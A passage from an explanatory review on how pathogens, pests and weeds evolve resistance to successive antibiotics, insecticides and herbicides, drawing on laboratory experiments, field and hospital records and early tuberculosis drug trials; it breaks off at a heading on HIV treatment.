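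The earlier estimate that resistance would take 131 generations to fade after treatment stopped assumed a constant fitness cost of 10%. In the 1990s, Schrag and Perrot let streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* evolve without the drug, expecting resistance to decline. According to the review *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance*, it persisted because the bacteria acquired compensatory mutations, which reduce the fitness cost of resistance, usually without removing the resistance. If such a mutation cut the cost from 10% to 1%, resistance would take about 1,375 generations to fade instead of 131.

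Streptomycin resistance comes from a change in the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins, and this change can slow protein-building. The compensatory mutations alter other parts of the ribosome and restore normal or near-normal speed. Andersson and Levin reviewed this work, including a fuller 1997 study by Schrag, Perrot and Levin, in *The biological cost of antibiotic resistance* (1999). They explain that bacteria rarely become susceptible again because only one exact change restores the original gene, whereas many different changes can compensate. After compensation, a bacterium that regains the original gene may even grow less well than its resistant relatives, because its other mutations now suit the resistant version.

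Later experiments mostly agree. In *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes* (2026), streptomycin-resistant bacteria acquired mutations in the same two ribosomal genes as in the 1990s work. Their fitness rose by 2–4% and their resistance did not change. *Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes* (2024) followed 16 costly resistant mutants, each in three separate lineages, and most recovered some or all of their growth rate within 100 generations. The bacteria grew in the antibiotic throughout, so susceptible ones could not have come back, and the experiment can't show whether resistance would have lasted without the drug.

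Resistance does sometimes disappear. Andersson and Levin list *Salmonella* resistant to the antibiotic fusidic acid that regained the original, susceptible gene while evolving in mice. In laboratory medium, similar bacteria instead acquired mutations that offset the harm resistance did to them, and they often stayed resistant. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* (2019) describes another way resistance can decline, in which the resistance mutation remains but new mutations reduce both the harm it does to the bacteria and the level of resistance. Most earlier experiments used bacteria with a single resistance mutation, while bacteria from patients usually carry several. Laboratory experiments therefore give good reason not to count on susceptibility returning, but they don't rule it out.

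### Does resistance to one drug create a weakness to another?

Resistance to one drug sometimes makes bacteria more vulnerable to a second, an effect called collateral sensitivity, which is the opposite of cross-resistance. If this effect were reliable, a rotation might need only two drugs, each removing resistance to the other, instead of the 22 or so in the earlier example.

Imamovic and Sommer (2013), in *Use of collateral sensitivity networks to design drug cycling protocols*, evolved *E. coli* to resist each of 23 antibiotics and tested how resistance to one changed its sensitivity to the others. They identified hundreds of sets of drugs that might work when used in rotation. They then showed in the laboratory that alternating gentamicin and cefuroxime selected against resistance to either.

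A weakness found in a few populations may not appear in the next one. Nichol, Rutter and colleagues (2019), in *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution*, evolved 60 populations of *E. coli* from the same parent strain under the antibiotic cefotaxime, transferring the most resistant colonies to a fresh plate ten times. They then tested eight other drugs. For each drug, at most about one population in 30 had become more vulnerable. Nearly all had become more resistant to two of the drugs. Of the 12 populations sequenced, one had become more vulnerable to three drugs through a mutation that the other 11 lacked. Those 11 showed either no change or more resistance to the same three drugs.

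Nichol and colleagues also simulated evolution under 15 antibiotics, using measured growth rates for *E. coli* with every combination of four mutations. If a researcher picked a pair of drugs because a single run showed collateral sensitivity, the first drug would cause resistance to the second in about 51% of further runs, on average. This figure may be too pessimistic for unrelated drugs, because all 15 belonged to the same family and all four mutations were in one gene.

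Chauhan, Enkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary trajectories determine feasibility of collateral sensitivity-based antibiotic treatment strategies*, tested whether resistance to ciprofloxacin makes bacteria more vulnerable to gentamicin. They first built 64 strains of *E. coli* covering every combination of six mutations common in resistant bacteria from patients, and none was more vulnerable. They then evolved 30 lineages under rising doses of ciprofloxacin, and 43 of the 150 bacteria they sampled were more vulnerable. But the vulnerable bacteria grew slowly, taking about 34 minutes to double compared with 23 for the others. After 100 generations without antibiotics, 15 of 30 lineages descended from vulnerable bacteria grew faster, and nine of those had lost some or all of the vulnerability. Compensatory evolution, which restores growth, can therefore remove the vulnerability that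 gentamicin was supposed to exploit.

The result also depended on the species. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, eight of nine lineages became more vulnerable to gentamicin, probably because their mutations increased production of a pump that expels ciprofloxacin, while pumps that expel gentamicin became scarcer. In *Acinetobacter baumannii*, no lineage became more vulnerable and six of nine became more resistant. Switching from ciprofloxacin to gentamicin could therefore help against *P. aeruginosa* but fail against *A. baumannii*, which is a problem when doctors don't yet know which species is causing an infection.

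*Dynamic collateral sensitivity profiles highlight opportunities and challenges for optimizing antibiotic treatments* (2025) tracked *Enterococcus faecalis*, another gut bacterium, in four populations per drug and found that the side effects of resistance changed over eight days of selection. Collateral sensitivity is real, and *P. aeruginosa* looks like a promising target, but a drug cycle designed from a few populations could easily fail in a patient.

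### One-toxin and two-toxin plants

The bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, makes proteins that kill certain insects that eat them. Plant breeders have put the genes for these toxins into crops, and a plant with two toxins is a combination in the sense used above. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2003), in *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution*, compared ways of using two toxins against diamondback moths, whose caterpillars eat cabbages and broccoli. In a greenhouse, some moth populations lived with broccoli that made both toxins. Others lived with both kinds of one-toxin plants, either at the same time or one after the other. After 24 generations, the two-toxin plants had delayed resistance.

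*Plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2002) gives interim results after 18 generations. In the cages with one-toxin plants, resistance genes made up more than half of the relevant gene copies, whether the moths were exposed to the two kinds of plant together or in sequence. In the cages with two-toxin plants, the figures were 0.22 and 0.07. The interim report and the final paper give different starting frequencies, so these figures are better for comparing the cages than for calculating how fast resistance grew.

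The experiment was a hard test for the combination because resistance genes were common at the start. Their frequencies were about 10% for one toxin and 20% for the other, according to the final paper, well above the 0.01% to 1% that Georghiou and Taylor consider typical. If resistance is recessive and the two genes are independent, about one moth in 2,500 could survive on the two-toxin plants from the start. If each gene had a frequency of 0.1%, the figure would be one in a trillion. The experiment therefore supports the models' ranking of the strategies, but the length of the delay probably doesn't carry over to farms.

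Farmers rarely replace all their old plants at once. In *Concurrent Use of Transgenic Plants Expressing a Single and Two Bacillus thuringiensis* (2005), Zhao, Cao and colleagues grew one-toxin and two-toxin broccoli side by side. The moths started with resistance frequencies of about 0.10 and 0.34. They adapted to the two-toxin plants faster in this mixture than on two-toxin plants alone, where few or none survived. The one-toxin plants worked like the moderate band on the agar plate. Moths that resisted one toxin could breed on them, so more of their descendants had only the second toxin left to overcome.

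*Potential shortfall of pyramided transgenic cotton for insect resistance management* reports that bollworms selected with one Bt toxin survived better on cotton containing both that toxin and a second one. The second toxin was therefore less reliable against insects resistant to the first than the pyramiding strategy requires.

Changing toxins from one generation to the next may not help either. In *Rotation of Multiple Single-Gene Transgenic Crops Did Not Slow the Evolution*, Wang, Quan and colleagues (2023) alternated two or three Bt toxins in the diet of Asian corn borers. This did not slow the evolution of resistance to two of the toxins, Cry1F and Cry1Ie.

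### Resistance to RNA-based insecticides

A newer kind of insecticide uses double-stranded RNA to switch off a gene that the insect needs to live. The insect's cells cut the RNA into pieces and use them to find and destroy the gene's messenger RNA, which the cells need to make the gene's protein. Manufacturers can target another gene by changing the RNA's sequence, so a failed product might seem easy to replace.

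In *Development and characterization of the first dsRNA-resistant insect population* (2018), Khajuria, Ivashuta and colleagues at the seed company Monsanto screened western corn rootworms from the field and then selected them in the laboratory for resistance to double-stranded RNA (dsRNA). The resistant rootworms took up less of the RNA from their guts. They also resisted every other dsRNA the team tested, whichever gene it targeted.

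Colorado potato beetles, which had become resistant to one insecticide after another on Long Island, gave a similar result. *Selection for high levels of resistance to double-stranded RNA (dsRNA)* (2021) describes beetles that became more than 11,100 times as resistant to dsRNA after nine rounds of selection on leaves coated with it. They also resisted dsRNA that targeted a different gene. Their resistance to a Bt toxin rose only about fourfold, so a product that works differently would probably still control them. The dsRNA resistance was recessive, so a refuge could slow its spread.

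We can't tell from these experiments how soon farmers will have the same problem. *First Sprayable Double-Stranded RNA-Based Biopesticide Product Targets Proteasome Subunit Beta Type-5*, which reports tests of the spray ledprona, points out that the researchers in the potato beetle experiment started with insects from many regions and exposed them to rising doses of RNA for nine generations. Farmers are more likely to alternate products, and one field may not contain all the genes that the researchers brought together. But the researchers did not create those genes, so some wild beetles probably carry them.

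### Migration, natural enemies and farmers' choices

A closed cage or flask keeps out susceptible immigrants, which can slow resistance in a field, and resistant ones, which could bring it in from elsewhere. In bacterial experiments, it also keeps out genes from other bacteria. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* (2025) used smaller agar plates for 9 to 13 days and lists among its limits that it tested one laboratory strain and did not study gene transfer between bacteria. A hospital strain may acquire resistance from a neighbouring bacterium in one step, while the bacteria on the plate had to build it up mutation by mutation.

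Few of these experiments include the pest's predators. In *Natural Enemies Delay Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) added ladybirds to cages of diamondback moths and Bt plants. In cages with both ladybirds and an unsprayed refuge of ordinary plants, moth numbers were very low after six generations and resistance evolved significantly more slowly. In cages with neither, the caterpillars stripped the Bt plants bare within four to five generations.

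Human decisions are harder to reproduce in an experiment. The morbidostat raises the dose for as long as the experiment runs, whereas a doctor may stop treatment and a farmer may change products or ignore advice about refuges. Liu and colleagues did test spraying the refuge, a choice a farmer might well make. The ladybirds and the spray together kept moth numbers low, so the field would have looked well protected, but resistance to the Bt toxin evolved faster.

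## What field and hospital records show

Farm and hospital records reflect conditions that cage and flask experiments leave out, but they are harder to interpret because they rarely include an untreated group for comparison and because people look for resistance much more thoroughly in some places than in others.

### Insecticides from DDT to neonicotinoids

Farmers and health workers began using DDT widely in the 1940s, and by 1947 researchers had confirmed resistance in houseflies. IRAC's *Introduction to Resistance*, a guide from the pesticide industry's committee on insecticide resistance, lists eight groups of insecticide that followed DDT, and resistance to them appeared some 2 to 20 years after their introduction. According to Georghiou, people had expected organophosphates, which break down sooner than DDT and its relatives, to select less strongly for resistance. But by 1984, 47%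 of the resistant insect and mite species on his list resisted organophosphates.

Australian cattle owners went through several of these replacements to control ticks. At 76% of the sites in one survey, more than a tenth of the ticks resisted organophosphates, too many for acceptable control. Owners came to rely on chemicals called amidines, which began to fail after 1980, and then turned to pyrethroids. The ticks already tolerated pyrethroids slightly because of earlier exposure to DDT.

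Georghiou's list of resistant insects and mites grew from 7 species in 1938 to 224 in 1969 and 447 in 1984. By then, 17 species resisted all five main chemical classes. Bills, who helped build a database of such reports, put the count at 543 by 2002. The Arthropod Pesticide Resistance Database has since recorded 632 species and 18,871 cases of resistance.

These counts are a poor guide to how much control farmers have lost. A case in Bills's database is the first peer-reviewed report of a species resisting a particular product in a country or region, so one resistant field can count as much as a thousand. The number of resistant species can also grow more slowly while resistance gets worse. Between 1980 and 1984, Georghiou's species list grew by only 4.4%, but the number of pairs of a species and an insecticide it resisted grew by 9.4%, because pests already on the list were becoming resistant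 to more chemicals. Repeated tests in one place are more informative. In Ocós, Guatemala, the share of malaria mosquitoes that DDT could kill fell from nearly 100% in 1959 to 5% in 1980.

Neonicotinoids reached the market in the early 1990s and became the world's most widely used class of insecticide. They work at low doses and spread through the whole plant, so seed companies can coat the seed with them before anyone knows whether pests will appear. *Neonicotinoids in global agriculture* (Bakker, Van der Werf and colleagues, 2020) puts the neonicotinoid share of the market at 24%. In 2011, American farmers planted coated seed on 42 million hectares, or 57% of the land under maize, soybean and cotton.

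Bakker and colleagues count more than 1,000 reported cases of neonicotinoid resistance, including 250 in the whitefly *Bemisia tabaci*, 120 in the green peach aphid and 105 in the cotton aphid. The brown planthopper, a major rice pest, is resistant across much of Asia. Some farmers responded by raising the dose, and others went back to older, more harmful insecticides. Seed coated with neonicotinoids also makes it harder to stop using them, because farmers lose the habit of checking for pests and may struggle to buy untreated seed.

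They conclude that neonicotinoids have entered the "crisis and disaster" phase of a pesticide treadmill, which they identified from older histories of cotton, banana and rice growing. The resistance cases fit that description better than the economics do. In the older histories, growers changed their practices only after major crop losses, whereas governments have restricted neonicotinoids mainly because they harm bees and other wildlife. Several EU countries then granted emergency permits, which suggests that farmers there still found the products useful.

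### How weeds overcame glyphosate

Glyphosate kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Farmers used it for 22 years before anyone confirmed a resistant weed, and some scientists thought resistance very unlikely. They estimated that only about five gene copies in 100 million would protect a plant. Researchers who caused random mutations in thale cress, a common laboratory plant, found no plants that resisted glyphosate, although about three in 100,000 resisted two other herbicides.

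Glyphosate-resistant ryegrass appeared in Australia in 1996, the year American farmers first planted crops engineered to survive the herbicide. Those farmers could now spray glyphosate over a growing crop, and many used little else. *Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds* (Alcántara‐de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports resistance in 62 weed species and 31 countries. Of 386 recorded cases, 117 involve weeds that also resist at least one other type of herbicide.

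The early forecasts considered mainly a single large change in the enzyme that glyphosate targets. Many weeds instead combined smaller changes, such as making extra enzyme, absorbing less glyphosate or moving less of it around the plant. When researchers separated two kinds of resistance gene in horseweed, plants with only one kind were seven or nine times as resistant as ordinary plants, depending on the kind, while plants with both were 45 times as resistant.

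First reports of glyphosate resistance in a new species fell from 3.1 a year in 2004–2019 to 1.2 a year in 2020–2025. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues don't see this as good news, because most weed species that can evolve resistance have probably already done so. They also warn against comparing countries by their recorded cases. The United States has nearly half of the total partly because its scientists look for resistance. The database lists only two cases for China and misses others that researchers there have published.

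Government researchers in Brazil have measured the infested land directly and found that glyphosate-resistant weeds now affect at least 26 million hectares, about 55% of the grain-growing area. Farmers' extra costs were an estimated $1.34 billion in 2025, not counting lost yield. Goosegrass raises the cost of weed control per hectare by about 420%, because the alternatives to glyphosate are more expensive and sometimes work less well.

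Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerate glufosinate, dicamba or 2,4-D. *Environmental Occurrence, Toxicity Concerns, Degradation Behavior, and Plant Resistance of Glufosinate-Ammonium* reports that researchers found glufosinate-resistant goosegrass in 2009. CropLife's *Restocking the Herbicides Toolbox* (2026) reports that waterhemp, one of the worst weeds in American soybeans, also resists glufosinate. Heap (2026), in *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database*, lists 275 weed species resistant to at least one herbicide and 548 unique cases, each a pairing of a weed with a type of herbicide it resists. There were 404 such cases in 2014. Weeds have evolved resistance to herbicides at 21 of the 31 known sites of action, the places in a plant's chemistry that herbicides attack.

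Replacing a chemical can also make resistance to the old one matter less. *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) notes that 71 species resisted the triazine herbicides, but that this resistance became less important once American farmers moved to glyphosate. But glyphosate was so cheap and effective that it shrank the market for other herbicides, and companies put less effort into finding new ones. By 2014 they had not introduced a herbicide with a new site of action for 30 years.

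### *Staphylococcus* from penicillin to vancomycin

Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, tested *Staphylococcus aureus* from infected patients soon after penicillin came into general use. About 14% of the strains were resistant in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. The resistant strains made penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys the drug. Barber concluded that resistant strains were spreading from patient to patient rather than developing separately in each one. Other British hospitals soon had the same problem, though an outbreak at Hammersmith could have exaggerated the trend in her figures.

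Chemists designed methicillin to withstand penicillinase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin, and British doctors began using it around 1960. Within about a year, Patricia Jevons had tested more than 5,000 strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* and found three that resisted methicillin. These were the first known examples of methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*, or MRSA, which later spread through hospitals around the world. MRSA builds its cell wall with an extra enzyme that methicillin barely affects, so it can survive without destroying the drug.

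Doctors then relied heavily on vancomycin. Japanese researchers found *S. aureus* with reduced susceptibility to it in 1996, and a fully resistant strain appeared in a Michigan patient in 2002, about 44 years after the drug's approval. That strain had acquired resistance genes from *Enterococcus*, a gut bacterium. Full resistance has remained very rare in *S. aureus*, with only a few dozen known cases, so penicillin's rapid failure was not a reliable guide to how long vancomycin would work.

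### Resistance to last-resort antibiotics

Gram-negative bacteria, which include *E. coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, have an outer membrane that keeps out many antibiotics. When they acquired enzymes that destroy the newer cephalosporins, doctors began to rely more on carbapenems. By the late 1990s some *Klebsiella* in the United States could destroy carbapenems as well. Doctors then went back to colistin, which they had largely stopped using because it can damage the kidneys. In 2015 Chinese researchers reported a colistin resistance gene, *mcr-1*, on a plasmid. They found *E. coli* carrying it in 21% of the farm animals they sampled but in 1% of samples from hospital patients, which suggested that colistin in animal feed was the main source of selection for resistance.

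In the European Union, bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* rose by 72% between 2019 and 2025, against a target of a 5% fall, according to Kommersant's *ВОЗ выразила беспокойство из-за роста заражений супербактерией в ЕС* (2026). Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that infections with cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* rose by more than 16%, when the target was a 10% fall. But the rate of bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*, another hospital bacterium, has almost halved since its 2021 peak, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

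The worldwide figures come from more than 23 million confirmed infections analysed in WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025). About one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the bacterium-drug pairs that WHO tracks, according to pharmaphorum's *WHO sounds alarm over rising tide of antibiotic resistance*. The one-in-six figure may be too high for infections in general, because doctors with few laboratory tests often save them for patients who have not responded to treatment. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) found that only 36% of countries report having a national reference laboratory equipped to test the bacteria and fungi on WHO's list.

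Estimates of deaths from drug resistance depend on what is assumed would have happened otherwise. Resistance directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021, assuming each of those patients would otherwise have had the same infection in a treatable form. A wider estimate of about 4.7 million, also given in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), covers deaths in which a resistant infection played any part. The projection of 39 million deaths in total from 2025 to 2050 uses the narrower definition.

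### What happened when use fell

In Finland, erythromycin resistance in group A streptococci, which cause sore throats and sometimes deadly infections, rose quickly around 1990. Health authorities asked doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides, the family of antibiotics that includes erythromycin. Seppälä and colleagues reported in 1997 that daily macrolide use fell from 2.40 doses per 1,000 people in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992, and then stayed low. Resistance fell from 16.5% of samples in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996.

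This is one of the best-known successes, but resistance fell slowly. If the odds of resistance had kept falling at the same rate, resistance would have taken about 12 more years to reach 1%. The fall in prescribing may not explain all of the decline, since strains of group A streptococci replace one another naturally.

British doctors cut their use of sulphonamides far more sharply, from about 320,000 prescriptions in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999. Enne and colleagues reported in 2001 that resistance in *E. coli* at a London hospital had nevertheless risen from 39.7% to 46.0%. Their main explanation was that sulphonamide resistance genes often sit on the same plasmids as genes for resistance to other drugs, so taking one of those drugs also selects for sulphonamide resistance. Resistance may also have persisted because it reduced the bacteria's fitness only slightly, as in the laboratory experiments.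 Doctors in Kronoberg county, Sweden, cut trimethoprim use by 85% for two years but saw little change in resistance.

Danish farms provide good evidence for the plasmid explanation. Denmark banned avoparcin, a growth promoter related to vancomycin, in 1995. Aarestrup and colleagues found that avoparcin resistance in one species of *Enterococcus* from chickens fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs it stayed at about 20% for the first few years. The pig bacteria carried avoparcin resistance together with resistance to tylosin, which farmers were still giving to pigs. When farmers cut back on tylosin in 1998 and 1999, avoparcin resistance in pigs also fell to 6%.

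China stopped using colistin to promote animal growth in 2017. Yang Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that between 2015–2016 and 2017–2018, the share of samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* fell from 34% to 5% in pigs and from 18% to 5% in chickens. Resistance fell much faster than in Finland. Feed had exposed whole herds to the drug, so the ban removed far more selection for resistance than a campaign to reduce prescriptions for sore throats. Resistance genes remained in both countries and could spread again if use returned.

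### Cases where resistance never came

Doctors have treated group A streptococci with penicillin for about 80 years, and nobody has confirmed a fully resistant strain from a patient. The bacteria can evolve resistance to other antibiotics, as they did to macrolides in Finland. They have also remained under selection from penicillin, which is still a standard treatment for the infections they cause.

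In 1998, Horn and colleagues reviewed possible reasons why group A streptococci had not become resistant to penicillin. The bacteria may be unable to make penicillinase, or may be harmed by it. Penicillin blocks several of the enzymes that build the cell wall, and resistant versions of these enzymes may leave the bacteria too weak to survive. Group A streptococci may also rarely acquire useful genes from other species. The closely related pneumococci became resistant to penicillin by taking up pieces of cell-wall genes from other streptococci, so poor gene transfer is a plausible part of the explanation, though nobody has settled the question.

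Group A streptococcus could still develop resistance to penicillin. In 2020 Musser and colleagues found mutations in one of penicillin's target enzymes in about 2% of 7,025 genomes of the bacterium. Some of these strains were less susceptible to penicillin or related drugs, although ordinary treatment should work.

Some fungicides have also remained effective for unusually long. Growers have sprayed copper on vines since the 1880s, and sulphur for even longer. Mancozeb, a synthetic fungicide from the 1960s, reacts with many proteins in a fungus, so a change in one of them gives the fungus little protection. According to Georghiou, 59 of the 70 fungal species reported to resist fungicides by 1979 resisted benomyl, which attacks a single protein. Resistance to copper, sulphur and similar chemicals occurs, but it has rarely caused widespread failure.

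A chemical that attacks many proteins in a fungus may also harm other living things. The European Union has withdrawn approval for the multi-site fungicides mancozeb and chlorothalonil because of risks to health or the environment. In *Challenges facing the management of pesticide resistance in weeds*, Smith (2026) sets out the pesticide industry's argument that such withdrawals speed up resistance to the remaining chemicals because growers use them more. The industry has an interest in making this argument, but its conclusion follows from the spread formula if growers treat more of the population with fewer products.

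*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* examined 73 combinations of pest, toxin and country over the crops' first 25 years. Resistance had reduced control in the field in 26 of them, and another 17 showed early signs of resistance. In the other 30, the pests had not become less susceptible. The conditions expected to keep pests susceptible, such as plentiful refuges and recessive resistance, are largely those in the models.

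In most of these successes, the organism had no single change that would let it survive without seriously weakening it, and few of them can be explained by light use. A fungus needs several changes at once to survive a multi-site fungicide, as does an insect feeding on a two-toxin plant. Group A streptococci may have no workable change available, and corn borers apparently had no gene that protected them from DDT. A chemical with many targets can still fail if the organism destroys it before it reaches them, as *S. aureus* did to penicillin with penicillinase.

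This explanation is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. In 1995, glyphosate would have been on the list of successes, for good biochemical reasons. A long period without resistance is better evidence of durability when use has been heavy throughout, as with penicillin and copper, than when heavy use has only just begun.

### Why records rarely prove cause

In 2017, Harkins and colleagues compared the genomes of early MRSA strains and estimated that the bacteria had acquired the gene for methicillin resistance in the mid-1940s, well over a decade before methicillin was introduced. Penicillin, rather than methicillin, probably first made the gene useful, though methicillin may then have helped MRSA spread. The date when resistance was first reported is therefore a poor guide to when or why it arose.

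Resistance that closely tracks the amount of use is better evidence, though it can also mislead. In California's Imperial Valley in 1984, Georghiou found that whiteflies were more resistant to pyrethroids where growers had sprayed them more often, with a correlation of 0.87. Spraying probably selected for resistance, but growers whose whiteflies were already resistant may also have sprayed more because the treatment kept failing, which would produce the same correlation.

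Falling resistance is just as hard to explain. English hospitals reported about 7,700 MRSA bloodstream infections in 2003–04 and fewer than 1,000 in 2012–13, after a national campaign for cleaner hands, screening and more careful use of drips. But in Oxfordshire, Wyllie and colleagues found that the decline began before hospitals stepped up infection control, and that some strains declined much more than others. The campaign may well have helped, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute to it a decline that had already started.

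People replace pesticides and antibiotics for reasons other than resistance. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972 largely because it harmed wildlife, and doctors first gave up colistin because it damaged kidneys. Companies also bring out new products because patents expire. A list of successive chemicals therefore overstates how often resistance forced a change, unless someone checks why people switched.

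Laboratory experiments fill part of this gap, since they show directly that exposure selects for resistance. The closest field evidence comes from Danish pigs, in which resistance stayed high while one linked drug was in use and fell when farmers withdrew it. For most entries in the databases, it is reasonable to believe that chemical use caused the resistance, but impossible to say how much less resistance there would have been under another policy.

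### Is replacement still progress?

A long succession of chemicals may still have left people better off than they were before the first one. *E. coli*, for example, remained resistant to sulphonamides even after doctors had nearly stopped using them, but later resistance did not undo the drugs' earlier gains. In 2010 the economists Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith compared American deaths from diseases that sulphonamides could treat with deaths from diseases they could not, and estimated that the drugs had cut deaths in childbirth by 24–36% between 1937 and 1943.

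*S. aureus* has evolved resistance to one drug after another, yet patients with the bacterium in their blood are far more likely to survive than they once were. Before penicillin, 82% of 122 such patients at Boston City Hospital died. In recent studies, about a quarter die within three months. Better surgery and intensive care account for part of the improvement, but the successive antibiotics probably contributed substantially too.

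The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated that deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 or over. Vaccination and cleaner water probably explain much of the fall. They prevent infections, so they can reduce deaths from resistance without replacing the drugs that no longer work.

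As Brazilian growers adopted engineered crops, most of them glyphosate-resistant, soybean yields rose by 66%, maize by 61% and cotton by 74%. Better varieties, fertiliser and machinery arrived over the same period, so glyphosate doesn't account for the whole increase. The herbicide also made weed control cheaper and let farmers plough less, which reduced soil erosion and fuel use.

The evidence on toxicity is more disputed. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that engineered crops reduced pesticide use by 867 million kg, or 6.5%, and lowered a score of its environmental impact by 15.3%. Brookes works for a consultancy and relies partly on industry data, and his score measures how hazardous each chemical is but not how much of it people or wildlife encounter. He also finds that resistant weeds have reduced these gains. He estimates that herbicide-tolerant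 soybeans in the United States needed about 12% more herbicide by weight in 2024 than conventional soybeans would have, although their impact score was still 6% lower.

Brookes also discusses a study by Schulz and colleagues, who found that pesticides on American maize became more toxic overall to pollinators and water invertebrates between 1998 and 2016. He replies that neonicotinoids caused the increase and that they kill different pests from the ones Bt maize controls. His reply is a fair defence of Bt maize, but not of newer insecticides in general. Neonicotinoids are usually less poisonous to people than the organophosphates they replaced, so the switch can make farm work safer while doing more harm to bees.

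Past gains are also a poor guide to the future if replacements become scarce. WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) found 90 antibacterial products in clinical trials or under regulatory review in February 2025, including 50 conventional antibiotics. WHO assessed 27 of the conventional antibiotics, excluding those for tuberculosis, for cross-resistance with existing drugs. It found good evidence of no cross-resistance for only five. Another ten had promising features but too little published data. In the preceding 14 months, regulators had approved four products and developers had dropped ten. None of the three newly approved conventional antibiotics met WHO's standard for innovation, so bacteria that resist older drugs may already have some resistance to them.

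## Trials that compared ways of using drugs and insecticides

Randomized trials can compare policies in a way that surveillance records can't. Researchers assign treatments to patients, wards or villages at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Doctors began running such trials in tuberculosis just as resistance was undermining the first effective drug.

### Why tuberculosis needed more than one drug

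Streptomycin, discovered in 1944, was the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis in patients. Postwar Britain could afford only a little of it, so the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funded the country's medical research, ran a trial comparing streptomycin plus bed rest with bed rest alone, the usual treatment. The trial, published in 1948, included 107 patients aged 15 to 30 with severe disease in both lungs. Organisers opened a sealed envelope for each patient to learn which treatment to give. The 55 patients given streptomycin usually received it for four months.

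Crofton (2004), who coordinated the trial at Brompton Hospital in London, describes its results from the wards in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. In the first six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin died, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. In the next six months, 8 more died in the streptomycin group and 9 in the bed-rest group. Crofton often saw patients improve on streptomycin and then deteriorate as their bacteria became resistant. Fox, Sutherland and Daniels followed up the same patients after five years and found that 32 of the streptomycin group and 35 of the others had died, so streptomycin alone had delayed many deaths but prevented few.

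*Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* (Bignall, Clegg and colleagues, 1950) reports that resistance had appeared in 35 of 41 cases, usually within two months. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017), a history, puts the figure at 20% of patients. The higher figure is more credible because Crofton was one of Bignall's co-authors and they were writing soon after the trial.

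Marjorie Pyle, an American bacteriologist, had already measured the process in patients' sputum. In one case, one bacterium in 88,750 was resistant even before treatment, and one in 367 was resistant after five weeks, roughly a threefold rise every week.

Bignall and colleagues hoped that resistant bacteria would compete poorly without the drug, so that breaks in treatment would let susceptible bacteria recover. They randomly assigned 45 patients to streptomycin in alternate weeks, in alternate months, or every day in either one dose or four. Each group was given the same total dose over six months. None of the schedules delayed resistance. In one patient on alternate months, resistant bacteria first appeared during a break. With only 9 to 13 patients per group, the trial could have missed a short delay, but they had designed it to detect an average delay of a month.

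Adding another drug worked far better. Jörgen Lehmann, at the Swedish company Ferrosan, had developed para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), which also acts against tuberculosis. In 1948 the MRC began a trial comparing streptomycin, PAS and the two together. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that streptomycin resistance appeared within 120 days in 70% of cases on streptomycin alone, but in at most 9% of cases on both drugs. Crofton notes that PAS alone also failed, because of resistance to PAS.

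The MRC then compared doses of PAS taken with streptomycin. Patients who took 5 g of PAS a day did about as well as those who took 20 g, but after five months, streptomycin resistance had appeared in 41% of the low-dose group and 7% of the high-dose group. Doctors who looked only at their patients' health would have had no reason to prefer the higher dose.

Doctors began testing isoniazid against tuberculosis in 1952. It was cheap and easy to take as a tablet, but when used alone it led to resistance in 70% of cases after three months. The MRC therefore told doctors never to prescribe one drug alone, according to *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015), a history of tuberculosis treatment in Britain. Doctors soon began combining isoniazid, streptomycin and PAS. For each of these drugs, between 1% and 3% of patients already had resistant bacteria, and adding a third drug meant these patients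 still received two that worked. With one to two years of treatment, relapse rates fell as low as 4%.

Cure also depended on how long and how reliably patients took the drugs. Crofton's team in Edinburgh traced treatment failures to resistance caused by poor prescribing or missed doses. The team combined drugs carefully, followed patients closely, and eventually reported curing every patient with tuberculosis of the lungs. That result did not come from a randomized comparison, and foreign doctors doubted it for years, but teams in Birmingham and Manchester later got similar results.

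Rifampicin, which came into use in the late 1960s, made tuberculosis treatment much shorter. *Short-course chemotherapy in pulmonary tuberculosis* (1975) reports a British trial in patients with few or no cavities in their lungs. They took rifampicin and isoniazid, with a third drug for the first two months. Of 174 patients treated for six months, five relapsed in the following year. None of the 177 treated for twelve months relapsed in the six months after treatment. Longer treatment prevented a few relapses, but six months was enough for nearly everyone.

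### HIV treatment from one drug to three

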